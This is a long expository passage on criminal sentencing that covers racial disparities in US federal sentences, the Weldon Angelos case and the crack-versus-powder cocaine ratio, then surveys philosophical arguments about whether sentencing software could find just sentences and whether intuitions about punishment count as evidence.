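Researchers disagree partly about what to hold constant. Most studies compare black and white defendants with the same recommended sentence. Suppose a black man and a white man sold the same amount of the same drug, but the prosecutor charged only the black man with a crime that carries a ten-year minimum. The judge then gives each man the lowest sentence allowed, ten years for the black man and five for the white man. A study that compares people with the same recommended sentence would miss this disparity. Starr and Rehavi avoided this problem by following cases from arrest onwards. They also looked for a sudden jump in the racial gap at the time of the ruling instead of comparing long periods before and after. A jump is better evidence of what *Booker* itself did, but this method would miss a change that built up slowly as judges got used to their freedom. Yang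 found that the gap widened most after the appeal courts' powers were cut back in late 2007.

More of the racial gap seems to come from applying the formula than from judges departing from it. *Federal Criminal Sentencing* (2023) found that black defendants' sentences were about 19 months longer on average, before any adjustment. Demographic factors and the elements of the guidelines accounted for nearly 17 of those months. Some of those elements, such as a criminal record, may reflect real differences in conduct, while others may reflect earlier choices by police and prosecutors. In either case, a judge who followed the guidelines exactly would have reproduced most of the gap.

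### Weldon Angelos

In November 2004, two months before *Booker*, a federal judge in Utah sentenced Weldon Angelos, a 24-year-old music producer, for selling marijuana. Angelos had sold about half a pound to a police informant on three occasions, for $350 each time. The informant said Angelos had a pistol with him at two of the sales, though he never fired it or threatened anyone with it. Police later found more guns at his home.

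Prosecutors offered Angelos a plea deal of about 15 years in prison. When he refused, they added charges that would have meant at least 105 years if the jury had convicted him of everything. The jury convicted him on three counts of possessing a gun during a drug crime. The statute required five years for the first count and 25 for each further one, served one after another, for a total of 55 years, even though he had never been convicted of such a crime before. The guidelines recommended at least another six and a half years for the rest of his crimes.

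The judge, Paul Cassell, was a conservative with a reputation for being tough on crime. He called the sentence "unjust, cruel, and even irrational". His main argument was that more serious crimes carried shorter sentences. The guidelines allowed at most about 24 years for a first offender who hijacked an aircraft, and 14 for one who committed second-degree murder. On the same day, Cassell gave 22 years to a man who had beaten an elderly woman to death with a log. A system that punishes three marijuana sales more severely than killing someone fails at ordinal proportionality, and anyone can check this by reading the tables, whatever they feel about Angelos.

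Cassell also asked the jurors what sentence they thought was right. The nine who answered gave figures from five to 50 years, with an average of about 18 and a median of 15. This wide range fits what the surveys of judges found. But all nine chose less than 55 years, which shows that people can be very unsure what the right sentence is and still agree that a particular one is too long.

Cassell imposed the 55 years anyway, plus one day for the other counts. He said he would have found the punishment unconstitutionally disproportionate if he had been free to, but he thought he was bound by a 1982 Supreme Court decision upholding a 40-year sentence for a man with about nine ounces of marijuana. He urged the President to reduce the sentence to 18 years and Congress to change the law. The appeal court upheld the sentence. *Booker* would not have helped Angelos either, because a statute had fixed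 his 55 years.

Angelos left prison in 2016, after about 12 years, when prosecutors agreed to reduce his sentence. President Trump pardoned him in 2020. Congress changed the statute in 2018 so that the 25-year penalty applies only to someone who already has a final conviction for the same kind of gun crime. The same three counts would now carry 15 years, which was the median of the jurors' answers. The change did not automatically shorten such sentences for people already serving them.

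Any judge who applied the statute would have had to give Angelos at least 55 years, but the prosecutors could have lowered that minimum by not bringing the extra gun charges. Anderson and colleagues count differences between prosecutors as disparity too, but they point out that a system could remove disparity from every source and still produce unjust results if it leaves out something that matters.

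### Crack and powder

Crack is powder cocaine cooked with baking soda and water. But the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986 set the same five-year minimum sentence for dealing 5 grams of crack as for 500 grams of powder, and the same ten-year minimum for 50 grams as for 5 kilograms. The Commission then applied this 100-to-1 ratio to every other quantity in the guidelines. A wholesaler caught with 400 grams of powder could get less time than a street dealer who had bought a little of it and cooked it. Roughly four in five people sentenced for crack in federal courts were black.

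Members of Congress had believed that crack was far more addictive than powder cocaine and far more closely linked to violence, but judges soon began to object to the sentencing ratio between the two. In 1994 Clyde Cahill, a federal judge in St Louis, ruled that the ratio was racially discriminatory and gave an 18-year-old first offender four years instead of the required ten. The appeal court reversed him. In 1997, 27 federal judges, all former chief federal prosecutors in their districts, wrote to Congress that the difference in sentences could not be justified.

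These objections were better evidence than one judge's unease over one defendant, because the judges all objected to the same feature of the rule and thought it erred in the same direction. Many had spent years prosecuting drug dealers and had no obvious reason to be lenient. The Commission, which had access to the data on drug crimes, agreed. It proposed equal treatment in 1995, but Congress blocked the change, and the Commission kept asking for a lower ratio in later reports.

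Derrick Kimbrough pleaded guilty in Virginia to dealing crack and powder cocaine and to having a gun. The guidelines recommended 19 to 22½ years in prison. If all of his cocaine had been powder, the range would have been about eight to nine years. The trial judge thought the crack guideline unjust and sentenced him to 15 years. An appeals court said that a judge could not reject the crack-to-powder ratio merely because he disagreed with it, but in 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Kimbrough v. United States*, by seven votes to two, that he could.

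Even so, 15 years was the lowest sentence the judge could give. The statutes required at least ten years for the crack and five more for the gun, and he could not go below those minimums over a policy disagreement. After *Kimbrough*, judges could reject the ratio in the Commission's guidelines, but they were still bound by the ratio in Congress's statutes.

It also let each judge choose a different replacement. Bennett, the Iowa judge who later wrote about anchoring, used a ratio of 20 to 1 in one case and told the parties in another, in 2009, that he would now use 1 to 1. Other judges stayed at 100 to 1. For crack dealers whose sentences were not fixed by a mandatory minimum, the punishment for the same amount of crack now depended on the judge's ratio. Each override may have brought one sentence closer to what the person deserved, but the overrides also brought back the differences between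 judges that the guidelines were meant to end. They did not help people whose judges agreed with the 100 to 1 ratio, or the thousands already in prison.

Only Congress could repair the rule for everyone. The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 raised the amounts of crack that trigger the five- and ten-year minimums to 28 and 280 grams, which lowered the ratio to 18 to 1. It also abolished a five-year minimum for merely possessing crack. People sentenced before the Act could not ask for shorter sentences under the new minimums until Congress allowed it in 2018, 32 years after the original law.

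The new thresholds gave prosecutors a different amount to aim for. Tuttle (2026) found that after the Act, the share of cases recorded at just over 280 grams rose sharply, and rose much more for black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones. He traced the increase to a minority of prosecutors. A measure of racial hostility in each state largely explained it, while differences in criminal history or in the amount of drugs the police seized did not.

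Attempts to remove the 18-to-1 ratio have failed. In 2021 the House of Representatives voted 361 to 66 to treat crack and powder cocaine equally, but the Senate never passed the bill. The Federal Docket lists seven principal changes in the guideline amendments due to take effect on 1 November 2026, and none concerns crack. A person convicted of dealing 28 grams of crack still faces the same five-year minimum as someone convicted of dealing 500 grams of powder.

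## Is there a correct sentence for the system to find?

The federal judges who rejected the 100-to-1 crack ratio thought they were moving sentences closer to the right ones, but they had no list of right sentences to check against. Unlike a bail prediction, a sentence can't be checked against later events, so it isn't obvious what it means to call a sentencing system more accurate than judges.

### Ryberg's three tests

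In *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, Ryberg (2024) asks how a court should choose between two systems that recommend sentences. He assumes that their makers have already dealt with bias, secrecy and cost, so the only remaining question is which system recommends better sentences. He considers three tests and finds a problem with each.

One test is closeness to human judges. If judges would give two years for a burglary, four for an assault and six for a rape, the better system is the one that comes nearest to those figures. Researchers can run this test, despite the difficulty that judges disagree with each other, and the Israeli study of retired judges scored its models in roughly this way. But the test makes the judges' answers correct by definition. Suppose a judge gives a man eight months and would have given him six if she had not been biased. A system that recommends six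 months then loses marks for getting it right. Hospitals hope that software for reading scans will catch things that radiologists miss, Ryberg points out, and by this test a sentencing system could never improve on judges at all. (In medicine, though, a biopsy can show who was right.)

Another test is how closely a sentence matches the best ethical theory of punishment. Ryberg thinks this test is correct in principle, and almost a truism, but nobody can apply it yet. Retributivists, who base punishment on desert, disagree with utilitarians, who judge it only by its effects on people's welfare. Others combine the two views, or argue that offenders forfeit some of their rights, that the state should make them compensate their victims, or that it should not punish anyone.

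Choosing one theory wouldn't be enough either, because none of them produces precise numbers. A utilitarian would have to know what a seventh month in prison does that six months don't, and the evidence is rarely that detailed. Retributivists have written much more about how to rank crimes than about how much punishment each deserves. Some suggest ranking all crimes by seriousness and all punishments by severity, then matching the two scales at the top and bottom. A crime halfway up the scale would then get about 15 years if the heaviest punishment is 30 years, but two and a half if the heaviest is five. The ranking is the same in both cases, so it can't determine how severe the heaviest punishment should be.

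Bronsther (2019) argues that the comparison between a crime and a punishment is remarkably vague. Suppose a judge can't say whether three years or four fits a burglary better. If they fitted equally well, changing one by a day would make one fit better than the other, and it plainly doesn't. Bronsther thinks that a wide range of sentences is therefore "not undeserved" for a given crime, and that a retributivist can justify only the least harmful of them. That would give a system a target, but the bottom of the range is presumably vague too, so programmers would still have to choose a number that the theory doesn't supply.

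Ryberg's remaining test is leniency. If courts generally punish too much, the more lenient system should be better, even if nobody knows exactly what sentences offenders deserve. Many theorists who agree on little else think that courts punish too much. The criminologist Michael Tonry concluded from research on deterrence and incapacitation that courts should send few offenders to prison, and for shorter times. Andreas von Hirsch, a leading retributivist, argued that prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes, whereas the lowest range in Scotland's new rape guideline starts at five years.

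The people who were angry about Hogg's sentence would reject the premise of this test. Even someone who accepts it won't be able to use the test to choose between two systems if neither is more lenient in every case. Ryberg imagines two systems, alpha and beta, and three offenders. Every sentence in the table is longer than the offender deserves.

| Offender | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 months | 4 months |
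| B | 6 months | 3 months |
| C | 8 months | 9 months |

Ryberg knows of no modern retributivist who has explained how to choose between systems like alpha and beta. Beta imposes 16 months in total and alpha 17, so beta involves slightly less undeserved punishment. But alpha is more lenient for two of the three people, and if B's crime was worse than A's, beta wrongly gives B a shorter sentence than A. Ryberg expects real choices to look like this, because governments are unlikely to consider systems that depart far from current sentences, and those that stay close will probably each be slightly harsher in some cases and more lenient in others.

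Taken literally, the leniency test also gives the best score to a program that punishes no one. To rule this out, someone has to set a minimum punishment, which requires the kind of theory that the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Averaging the experts

The philosopher Thomas Douglas replied to Ryberg in the same year with a way to compare systems despite the disagreement. A court would ask experts with different theories of punishment for the best sentence in each of a range of cases, and take the mean or median of their answers as the target. The better system would be the one that came closer to the targets over the whole range. Douglas offered this as a rule of thumb, not a definition of a just sentence, but he thought it "very likely" to pick out the better system.

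The proposal can handle Ryberg's example of the three offenders. If the experts' average sentence was two months for A, two for B and seven for C, alpha's sentences would be off by a total of six months and beta's by five, so the court should choose beta. Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing Algorithms*, called this a major advantage over his own leniency test, but he raised three objections to the proposal.

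Experts disagree about the kind of punishment as well as the amount. If one recommends prison and another recommends something else, there is no obvious average. *Enhancing the Measurement of Sentence Severity through Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Pina Sanchez and Gosling, 2022) discusses scales that put fines and prison terms on a single measure of severity, based on people's comparisons of different punishments. A court could use such a scale to find the average severity that the experts want, but that average wouldn't satisfy an expert who thinks imprisoning people is wrong, however short the term.

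Ryberg also doubts that an average is closer to the truth. Suppose a consequentialist, who judges punishment by its results, thinks a crime should get one year, and a retributivist thinks it should get three. The average is two years, which both consider wrong.

The two-year sentence is easier to defend than this suggests if it is treated as a hedge. If one of the experts is right, and each is equally likely to be, a two-year sentence is certain to be one year out. A sentence of one year or three years has an even chance of being exactly right and an even chance of being two years out, so its average error is also one year. The compromise is better if one error of two years is worse than two errors of one year, which is the assumption behind squaring the errors in the formula from *Noise*. It is also better if both experts may be partly right and the correct sentence lies between theirs.

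Ryberg's last objection, which he thinks may be the most important, is that the experts may have no figures to average, because their theories don't produce any. This is harder to answer. A retributivist would probably give a number if a court pressed her, but she would be relying on her own sense of proportion, much as a judge does, and perhaps on the sentences courts already give. The average would then summarize philosophers' intuitions instead of judges'.

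### Chiao's case for predicting judges

In *Predicting Proportionality*, the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao (2018) proposes software that would predict what sentence a judge in the same jurisdiction would regard as proportionate, rather than predicting crime as a risk score does. Programmers could check its accuracy by comparing its estimates with what judges went on to decide.

*Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* describes a scheme in which developers would train software on past cases, as in Malaysia, and judges could reject its estimates. Chiao wants judges to do so in highly unusual cases, but they would have to give reasons for their sentences. Their decisions would then go into the data. Chiao expects sentences to cluster more tightly around the same average.

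He prefers this to the fixed weights in *Sentencing by Computer*, because adding up weights assumes that moral judgement works by addition. Some philosophers, called particularists, deny this because they think the same fact can count in opposite directions in different cases. Being the victim's son might make a theft worse, because it betrays trust, but make a killing less blameworthy if the son was ending his father's pain. A single weight for "relative of the victim" would get one of these cases wrong. Chiao's software can work without a general principle about relatives, as long as sentences follow patterns in the facts. He thinks it would be surprising, and rather disturbing, if they didn't.

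Nobody would have to settle the purpose of punishment first, either, because the estimate reflects whatever mixture of aims the judges have had. Since the estimate is only advice, a prosecutor's choice of charge would not constrain the judge as it did under the binding federal guidelines.

None of this matters unless judges use the software, and Chiao notes that judges' indifference defeated earlier efforts to rationalize sentencing in Canada. But if judges rely heavily on the estimates, new cases in the data will partly reflect the software's past advice. Its predictions will then seem increasingly accurate even as they reveal less about what judges would have decided independently.

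### Thomsen's case for full automation

In *Iudicium ex Machinae* (2020), the philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen argues that software should ordinarily determine the sentence, not just advise on it. He says that we have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest to the just sentence, and that a properly designed system would come closer than judges do. He concludes that we ought to use such a system unless something else counts against it.

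One possible objection to automated sentencing is that every case is unique, so no program can include everything that matters. Thomsen replies that most facts about a case, such as the victim's favourite cereal, don't matter, and that we need a theory of just sentencing to tell which ones do. A programmer can include the facts that are relevant under that theory, and leaving out the rest does no harm. Under his scheme, prosecutors would still choose the charges, and a judge would still decide whether there were mitigating circumstances and enter the answer.

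Unlike Chiao, Thomsen rejects machine learning for this job. Machine learning works well when there are many past examples with known right answers, such as records of which days were rainy, but court records show the sentences judges gave, which may not be the ones they should have given. He wants programmers to write the rules by hand, starting from a theory.

Thomsen suggests combining several theories, weighted by how likely each is to be true. In his example, one theory has a 45 per cent chance of being true and implies a sentence of 30 days in prison, another has a 30 per cent chance and implies 180 days, and a third has a 25 per cent chance and implies 135 days. The weighted average is about 101 days.

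Thomsen says this simple version assumes that every theory treats each day of error as equally bad, but on that assumption the average is not the best choice. Cutting a day from a 135-day sentence would bring it closer to a theory with a 45 per cent chance of being true and further from theories with a combined 55 per cent chance, so it is better to stay at 135. The average is best if the harm rises with the square of the error. Thomsen also says that many theories treat excessive punishment as worse than excessive leniency, and that a proper model would have to allow for this. If each day of excess counts double, the best sentence falls to 30 days.

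| How bad an error is | Best sentence |
|---|---|
| Every day of error is equally bad | 135 days |
| The harm rises with the square of the error | 101 days |
| A day too many is twice as bad as a day too few | 30 days |

The theories and their probabilities are the same in all three rows. The programmers would have to choose a row, and the longest sentence in the table is more than four times as long as the shortest.

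Thomsen's argument depends largely on the program being "properly designed". A program with the right rules would apply them more reliably than a tired judge. But existing theories mostly identify which facts matter, and a program also needs the number of months each one is worth. If Ryberg is right that no theory supplies these numbers, nobody can yet build the system that Thomsen says we ought to use.

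Thomsen has a different worry, which he considers the most important objection to his own proposal. Politicians often win votes by promising harsher sentences, and in some countries judges use their discretion to soften the results. If such politicians controlled the program, it would impose harsh sentences and no judge could soften them. He concludes that automated sentencing may be desirable in theory, but that perhaps we ought not to try it.

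### If past sentences are too severe

Suppose courts have been giving an average of four years for a crime that deserves two. Chiao's software would pull judges towards four, so it faces Ryberg's objection to bunching sentences around an average that is too severe.

A defender of Chiao could say that treating like cases alike is valuable in itself, even when everyone is punished too harshly. *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* considers how this value might be combined with giving people the right amount of punishment. If equality always took priority, a petty thief would have to get 20 years because an earlier petty thief did. But always putting the right amount first would justify enormous differences between judges for even the smallest cut in the average sentence. It is sensible to weigh the two values against each other, but nobody has worked out how.

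This is less damaging to Chiao than it sounds, because if his software leaves the average alone and only narrows the differences between judges, equality counts in its favour and there may be nothing to weigh against that. The weighing problem arises when the software also changes the average. A more practical concern is that the software could make a harsh average harder to change. At present a judge who thinks four years is too long can give two, but with the software she would have to explain why she was giving half her colleagues' usual sentence.

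Chiao has since argued that courts should compare software with the judges they actually have, not with an ideal that nobody has achieved. Van Wingerden and Plesničar answer in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* that people can't call a change an improvement unless they know which ideal it is moving towards. They are right about the general level of sentences, because nobody can say that four years is better than five without some view of what the crime deserves. But people can recognise some faults without such a view. A court that stops giving black defendants longer sentences for the same conduct has improved, even if it doesn't know the right sentence for robbery.

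Ryberg describes a dilemma. If developers train a system on the sentences judges have passed, courts could use it, but it may reproduce sentences that are too severe. Developers could instead train it on the sentences offenders ought to have received. That system would be ethically sound, but its sentences would be so far from current ones that governments would probably reject it. It would also take a huge amount of work, because somebody would first have to specify the right level of punishment for each crime, and judges would then have to work out the right sentence in a large number of cases. With too few cases, the software might treat professional bank robbers and purse snatchers as the same kind of offender.

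Writing the rules by hand avoids using the old data, but the dilemma remains. If philosophers choose the numbers, the system will probably be too lenient for any parliament to adopt, and if politicians choose them, it may be at least as harsh as the courts are now.

A parliament could, however, compromise between the two options by basing predictions on past sentences and then shortening every predicted sentence by a published percentage. A cut of 10 per cent would fall far short of what von Hirsch wanted, but it might be politically possible, and if sentences are much too long, it would make them fairer as well as more consistent. A uniform cut would not correct mistakes in the ranking of crimes, such as the crack ratio.

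### What would make a verdict wrong?

Ryberg, Chiao and Thomsen all write as if a sentence could be too severe without anyone noticing. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral claim can be true when nobody recognises it, and a machine's chance of being right when people are wrong depends on the answer.

According to moral realists, there are facts about justice that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and a verdict is wrong if it doesn't match them. English courts once hanged people for theft, and a realist can say those sentences were unjust even if every judge at the time thought they were fine. If Bronsther is right about vagueness, there may be a range of just sentences, and a sentence is wrong only if it falls outside that range.

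On this view, a machine could identify the right sentence more reliably than people do, since humans have no exclusive access to moral facts. It might apply sound principles to thousands of cases without tiring, or detect that courts punish two equally serious crimes differently. But people would have difficulty recognising that it was right. If a program recommended one year where every judge gives five, nobody could measure which sentence was right. People would have to decide whether its reasons were convincing, using the same moral sense that the program was supposed to correct.

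Other philosophers think that people make moral truths, through a fair procedure or a shared practice. A fair lottery has no right winner until the draw picks one. Similarly, a sentence could be right because a fair hearing produced it, or because it fits the way a community punishes. On this view, a sentence is wrong if the court broke the procedure or departed from the practice. The Arizona appeal court, for example, could throw out Horcasitas's sentence because of the AI video without deciding that 10.5 years was too long.

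If shared practice makes a sentence right, Chiao's software could easily be more accurate than a judge, because it draws on thousands of cases and she remembers only her own. But on this version, it is hard to explain how a whole practice could be wrong. While most courts accepted the 100-to-1 ratio, a judge who rejected it would have been mistaken simply because she was in the minority. A defender could answer that the practice includes principles, such as equal punishment for equally serious crimes, and that the ratio violated them. That seems right, but then the software would need more than data on the usual sentences to find the correct one.

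If a sentence is right because a fair procedure produced it, a machine might predict the outcome perfectly and still be unable to replace the procedure, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election. Whether a program could be part of a fair procedure depends on whether fairness requires a human judge.

Moral sceptics think that there is no fact about what an offender deserves. In the philosopher A. J. Ayer's version of this view, calling a sentence unjust expresses disapproval, rather like booing. A verdict can still rest on a factual mistake, such as counting a conviction twice, or conflict with other verdicts that the same people approve of. A machine may be better than a judge at finding both kinds of fault, but if the sceptics are right, it can't be more accurate about what the offender deserves.

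Thomsen argues that moral scepticism is a self-defeating reason to keep machines out of sentencing. If there are no right answers in ethics, automating sentencing can't be morally wrong, and human judges are no more able than a program to find the just sentence. The argument is sound, but scepticism also undermines Thomsen's own case, which starts from a moral reason to get as close as possible to the just sentence.

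On any of these views, a judge can conclude that Weldon Angelos's 55 years for three marijuana sales was wrong. A realist can say that selling marijuana is less serious than murder, so it can't deserve a longer sentence. Someone who looks to shared practice can point to the shorter sentences that the guidelines set for worse crimes. A sceptic can say that the sentence clashed with the attitudes of the judge and of the jurors he asked. The views differ on a robber who gets six years from a judge and five from a system. A realist may think that one of those sentences is right and that nobody can find out which. On the practice view, the right sentence is roughly what other judges in the same jurisdiction would give. A sceptic thinks there is no right sentence to find.

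## Is a feeling of injustice evidence that a sentence is unjust?

A judge who thinks a system's sentence is wrong can sometimes point to a miscounted conviction or a missing fact. Often, though, she starts with only a feeling that five years is too much, or that a fine insults the victim. The feeling is evidence only if people are more likely to have it about unjust sentences than about just ones. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that feelings about punishment meet this standard.

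### The case for distrusting the feeling

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2005) describes an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. People heard about a brother and sister who had sex once, used two forms of contraception and came to no harm. Most said at once that it was wrong, and only then looked for reasons. They mentioned inbreeding, remembered the contraception and tried other reasons. Many ended up saying that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew.

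Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, makes a similar claim about punishment in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008). People often mention deterrence when asked in general why courts should punish, but they don't apply it to particular cases. In one study he cites, Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson varied how hard a crime was to detect and how much publicity the conviction would get. Someone who wanted to deter crime should punish more when offenders are rarely caught, and when more people will hear about the sentence. Neither fact made a significant difference. People told to think only about deterrence just made every punishment a bit harsher. Their outrage at the crime predicted the punishment they chose much better than either fact did.

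In another study, about companies that had harmed people, the correlation between average outrage and average punishment was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Greene concedes that people may have used "outrageous" just to mean "very wrong", in which case the correlation is unsurprising. Carlsmith and his colleagues asked people how outraged they actually felt and found a weaker but still fairly strong link.

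Both writers explain the outrage by evolution. Monkeys pick parasites off each other, and a monkey that takes this favour without returning it is likely to be attacked. Anger at cheats made cooperation pay, which helped angry animals pass on their genes. Singer thinks that the idea of desert grew out of this. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. People's sense that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even if it does no good, comes mainly from anger.
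2. Humans evolved this anger because it helped their ancestors cooperate and reproduce.
3. They would therefore feel it whether or not wrongdoers truly deserve to suffer.
4. A feeling that people would have in either case is poor evidence of which case is the true one.
5. So the feeling that an offender deserves to suffer should carry little weight.

Greene wrote in *Moral Tribes* (2013) that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the true principles of justice matched feelings that evolved for this purpose.

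The argument mostly undermines the feeling that a sentence is too short. A person can object to an eighth year in prison because it causes suffering and helps nobody, a reason Singer would accept. But if she objects that eight years is more than the crime deserves, she is relying on desert again.

### Empathy and the vivid individual

The psychologist Paul Bloom raises a different objection, which applies to pity as well as anger. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares empathy, by which he means feeling what you think another person feels, to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People tend to feel it for those who are attractive, nearby or like themselves. Bloom would prefer people to make decisions by weighing good and bad consequences and by using compassion, which he defines as caring about people without sharing their feelings.

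One of Bloom's examples is Willie Horton, a Massachusetts murderer who failed to return from weekend leave from prison and later raped a woman and attacked her fiancé. The case made the leave programme a political disaster. Bloom points to a 1987 report which found that prisoners who had been on leave were less likely to reoffend after release. Officials presumably chose the safer prisoners for leave, so this doesn't prove the programme worked. But if it did prevent some crimes, nobody could feel empathy for the people it protected, because nobody knows who they are.

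An experiment by Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, which Greene describes, isolates the effect of having a particular person in mind. Players in a money game could pay to punish a selfish player. Some had already drawn the number of the person they would punish, and others were about to draw it. Neither group knew anything else about the person, but those who had already drawn the number punished almost twice as much on average. The true effect may be smaller, because a 2016 review by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley of similar experiments, on helping people rather than punishing them, found only a very small average effect.

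Judges have a particular offender in front of them, and often a particular victim, while the people who write sentencing guidelines usually don't. Bloom's argument against relying on empathy therefore favours the guideline writers. It doesn't favour leniency or severity, because empathy for a victim can make people harsher. Bloom reports that people who scored higher on a test of empathy wanted tougher retaliation for atrocities they had read about.

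### Whether the argument proves too much

Wiegman (2017) says in *The Evolution of Retribution* that the most common objection to Greene's argument is that it would also discredit the belief that pain is bad. Evolution explains that belief just as easily, since animals that disliked pain lived longer. If this origin discredits the belief, Singer and Greene have no reason left to care about the consequences of punishment either.

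Singer replies that some moral beliefs seem to come from reason rather than evolution. People did not evolve a general love of strangers, so evolution can't easily explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally. This is a fair answer about equality, but he also needs the belief that suffering and death are bad, which seems at least as likely as anger to have evolved. He also relies on judgements about particular cases. *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics* (2015) points out that his well-known argument for giving to famine relief starts from the claim that a man should muddy his suit to save a drowning child. Greene asks, without settling the question, whether people should also stop loving their own children more than others, since evolution explains that too.

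Wiegman offers a narrower argument that avoids this problem. Anger makes people value punishment for its own sake. But on the evolutionary account, humans have this anger only because of the results punishment had. The feeling is therefore a bad guide to whether punishment has any value apart from its results. This reasoning doesn't undermine the belief that pain is bad.

He illustrates this with a game devised by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. Four strangers each got 20 units of money and could invest some in a shared project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four, so the group gained but the investor lost. By the sixth round, 59 per cent of players were investing nothing. In another version, players could punish somebody by paying one unit to take three from them, and 39 per cent were investing everything by the sixth round. More than 80 per cent punished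 at least once, although they would never meet that person again. They punished as often in the last round, when nobody could benefit later.

The players said that someone who had invested much less than the others would make them angrier than someone who had invested slightly less. So anger may be decent evidence of who behaved worse, even if it is no evidence that anyone deserves to suffer. Wiegman's argument also doesn't explain away the belief that nobody should get *more* punishment than he deserves. Anger pushes people to punish, so it is an unlikely source of a belief that limits punishment.

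Anyone who uses the sceptical argument to defend a sentencing system faces a further problem, because most systems have desert built into them. Scotland's rape guideline, for example, sets its ranges by culpability and harm. *Neuroscience and Institutional Choice in Federal Sentencing Law* (2010), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, reports that the US Sentencing Commission tried to start from a theory of punishment, gave up, and based its guidelines on average past sentences. The guidelines therefore contain the intuitions of earlier judges. An average is less noisy than one judge's feeling, but it is still no guide to desert if the feelings behind it are not.

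Bracanović (2025) argues in *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests* that the sceptics' ideas do favour algorithms. He uses the philosopher R. M. Hare's distinction, which Singer also uses, between everyday intuitive thinking and slower critical thinking about consequences. He argues that judges often decide intuitively and that an algorithm is closer to critical thinking. But he is writing about predicting reoffending, and the argument is weaker for deciding what punishment someone deserves. For Hare, intuitive thinking consists largely of following simple general rules because there isn't time to work everything out, and a sentencing grid is a set of such rules. Whoever writes or revises the grid has to do the critical thinking.

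### Revising rules and reactions together

The philosopher John Rawls thought people should take their moral reactions seriously but be willing to revise them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he starts from considered judgements, which people make calmly, with the relevant facts and nothing to gain. People then look for principles that fit these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they change whichever seems less secure, and continue until all their principles and judgements fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

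A judgement about a case can be a reason to revise a principle. The old LSD rule added years to a sentence for the weight of a sugar cube, which looks worse the more carefully people think about it, so the rule should change. Sometimes the judgement should be revised instead. For example, a judge might feel that a polite fraudster from a good family deserves less prison than a rude one. If she can't find any principle she accepts by which good manners reduce blame, she should drop the feeling.

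Singer objects that this method treats moral judgements like the observations a scientific theory has to explain. A moral theory has to set out what people ought to do, and it might be right even if it contradicted all their common judgements. People may think as they do about suicide, for instance, because Christianity dominated their society for nearly 2,000 years. The philosopher Norman Daniels defended a wider version of the method, in which people also consider where their judgements came from. Singer does not object to that version if it allows people to reject every ordinary moral belief, but he thinks it then becomes almost empty.

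A judge can't reject a sentencing guideline just because it feels wrong, and its drafters can't dismiss her reaction just because it conflicts with their rule. Each side has to ask what else it would have to give up to keep its position.

### Blame without feelings

The argument so far has assumed that blame exists independently of our feelings, which may detect it well or badly. Sentimentalists, who follow the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, think that moral judgements depend on feelings. On their view, complaining that feelings distort our judgements of blame is like complaining that a sense of humour distorts our judgement of jokes.

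P. F. Strawson gave an influential account of this kind in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). If somebody treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you would resent only the contempt. Strawson thought that holding people responsible consists largely of being prone to attitudes such as resentment, indignation and gratitude. The alternative, which he called the objective attitude, is to regard a person as something to manage, treat or restrain. A court that felt no indignation at anyone could still lock up dangerous people, but it is hard to say what it would mean by "deserve". If a computer printed "deserves four years", the word "deserves" would get its meaning from people who have these attitudes.

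On Strawson's account, angry reactions can be mistaken. People stop resenting someone, or think they should, when they learn that he slipped, didn't know, or is a small child. An angry public that doesn't know such a fact is mistaken by its own standards. Resentment also isn't measured in months, so the account gives more support to a judge who says "he was hardly to blame" than to one who says "four years, not five".

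Greene considers the reply that people may stand by their feelings simply because they are human feelings. He is uncomfortable acting on a feeling once he knows it is an accident of evolution, and he is now less willing to give his own wish for retribution any moral authority. A society could follow him and punish only for the sake of good results, but it would have to stop using blame as a reason for mercy as well as for harshness. For example, a court could still give a 17-year-old a shorter sentence because prison harms young people more, but not because a 17-year-old is less to blame.

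### Seeing what the rule leaves out

Some philosophers think a good judge perceives things about a person that no list of factors contains. They draw on Iris Murdoch, whose best-known example is a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law is vulgar and noisy. The woman suspects she is being snobbish and jealous, makes an effort to look again, and comes to see her daughter-in-law, who hasn't changed, as spontaneous and fun. The legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar argues that judges need the same kind of disciplined attention.

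Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, gives the example of autistic people, whose expressions and gestures others have long misread as meaningless. A judge might mistake a flat voice for a lack of remorse, then learn to hear it differently after spending time with autistic people. She wouldn't learn that from filling in a form with a box for remorse. Van Grunsven worries that judges will lose such skills if software does more of their work.

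Her example also shows how easily perception goes wrong. Van Domselaar accepts that this approach may do little to stop racism or sexism from affecting what a judge sees. Van Grunsven notes that employers won 92 per cent of cases in the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect, although the Act was meant to open jobs to disabled people. Some of those claims may have been weak, but she takes the figure as a sign that judges can undo lawmakers' progress. A judge who claims to have seen something special in a defendant is therefore more believable if she can say what it was, so that others can look for it.

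### What people agree on

Agreement between people is evidence that their feelings about justice aren't random. Robinson and Darley, two of the researchers in the deterrence study, have argued that people agree closely on which crimes are worse. In a later study by Robinson and Robert Kurzban (2007), 64 people ranked 24 short descriptions of thefts, frauds, assaults and killings by how much punishment each crime deserved. Their agreement was 0.95 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

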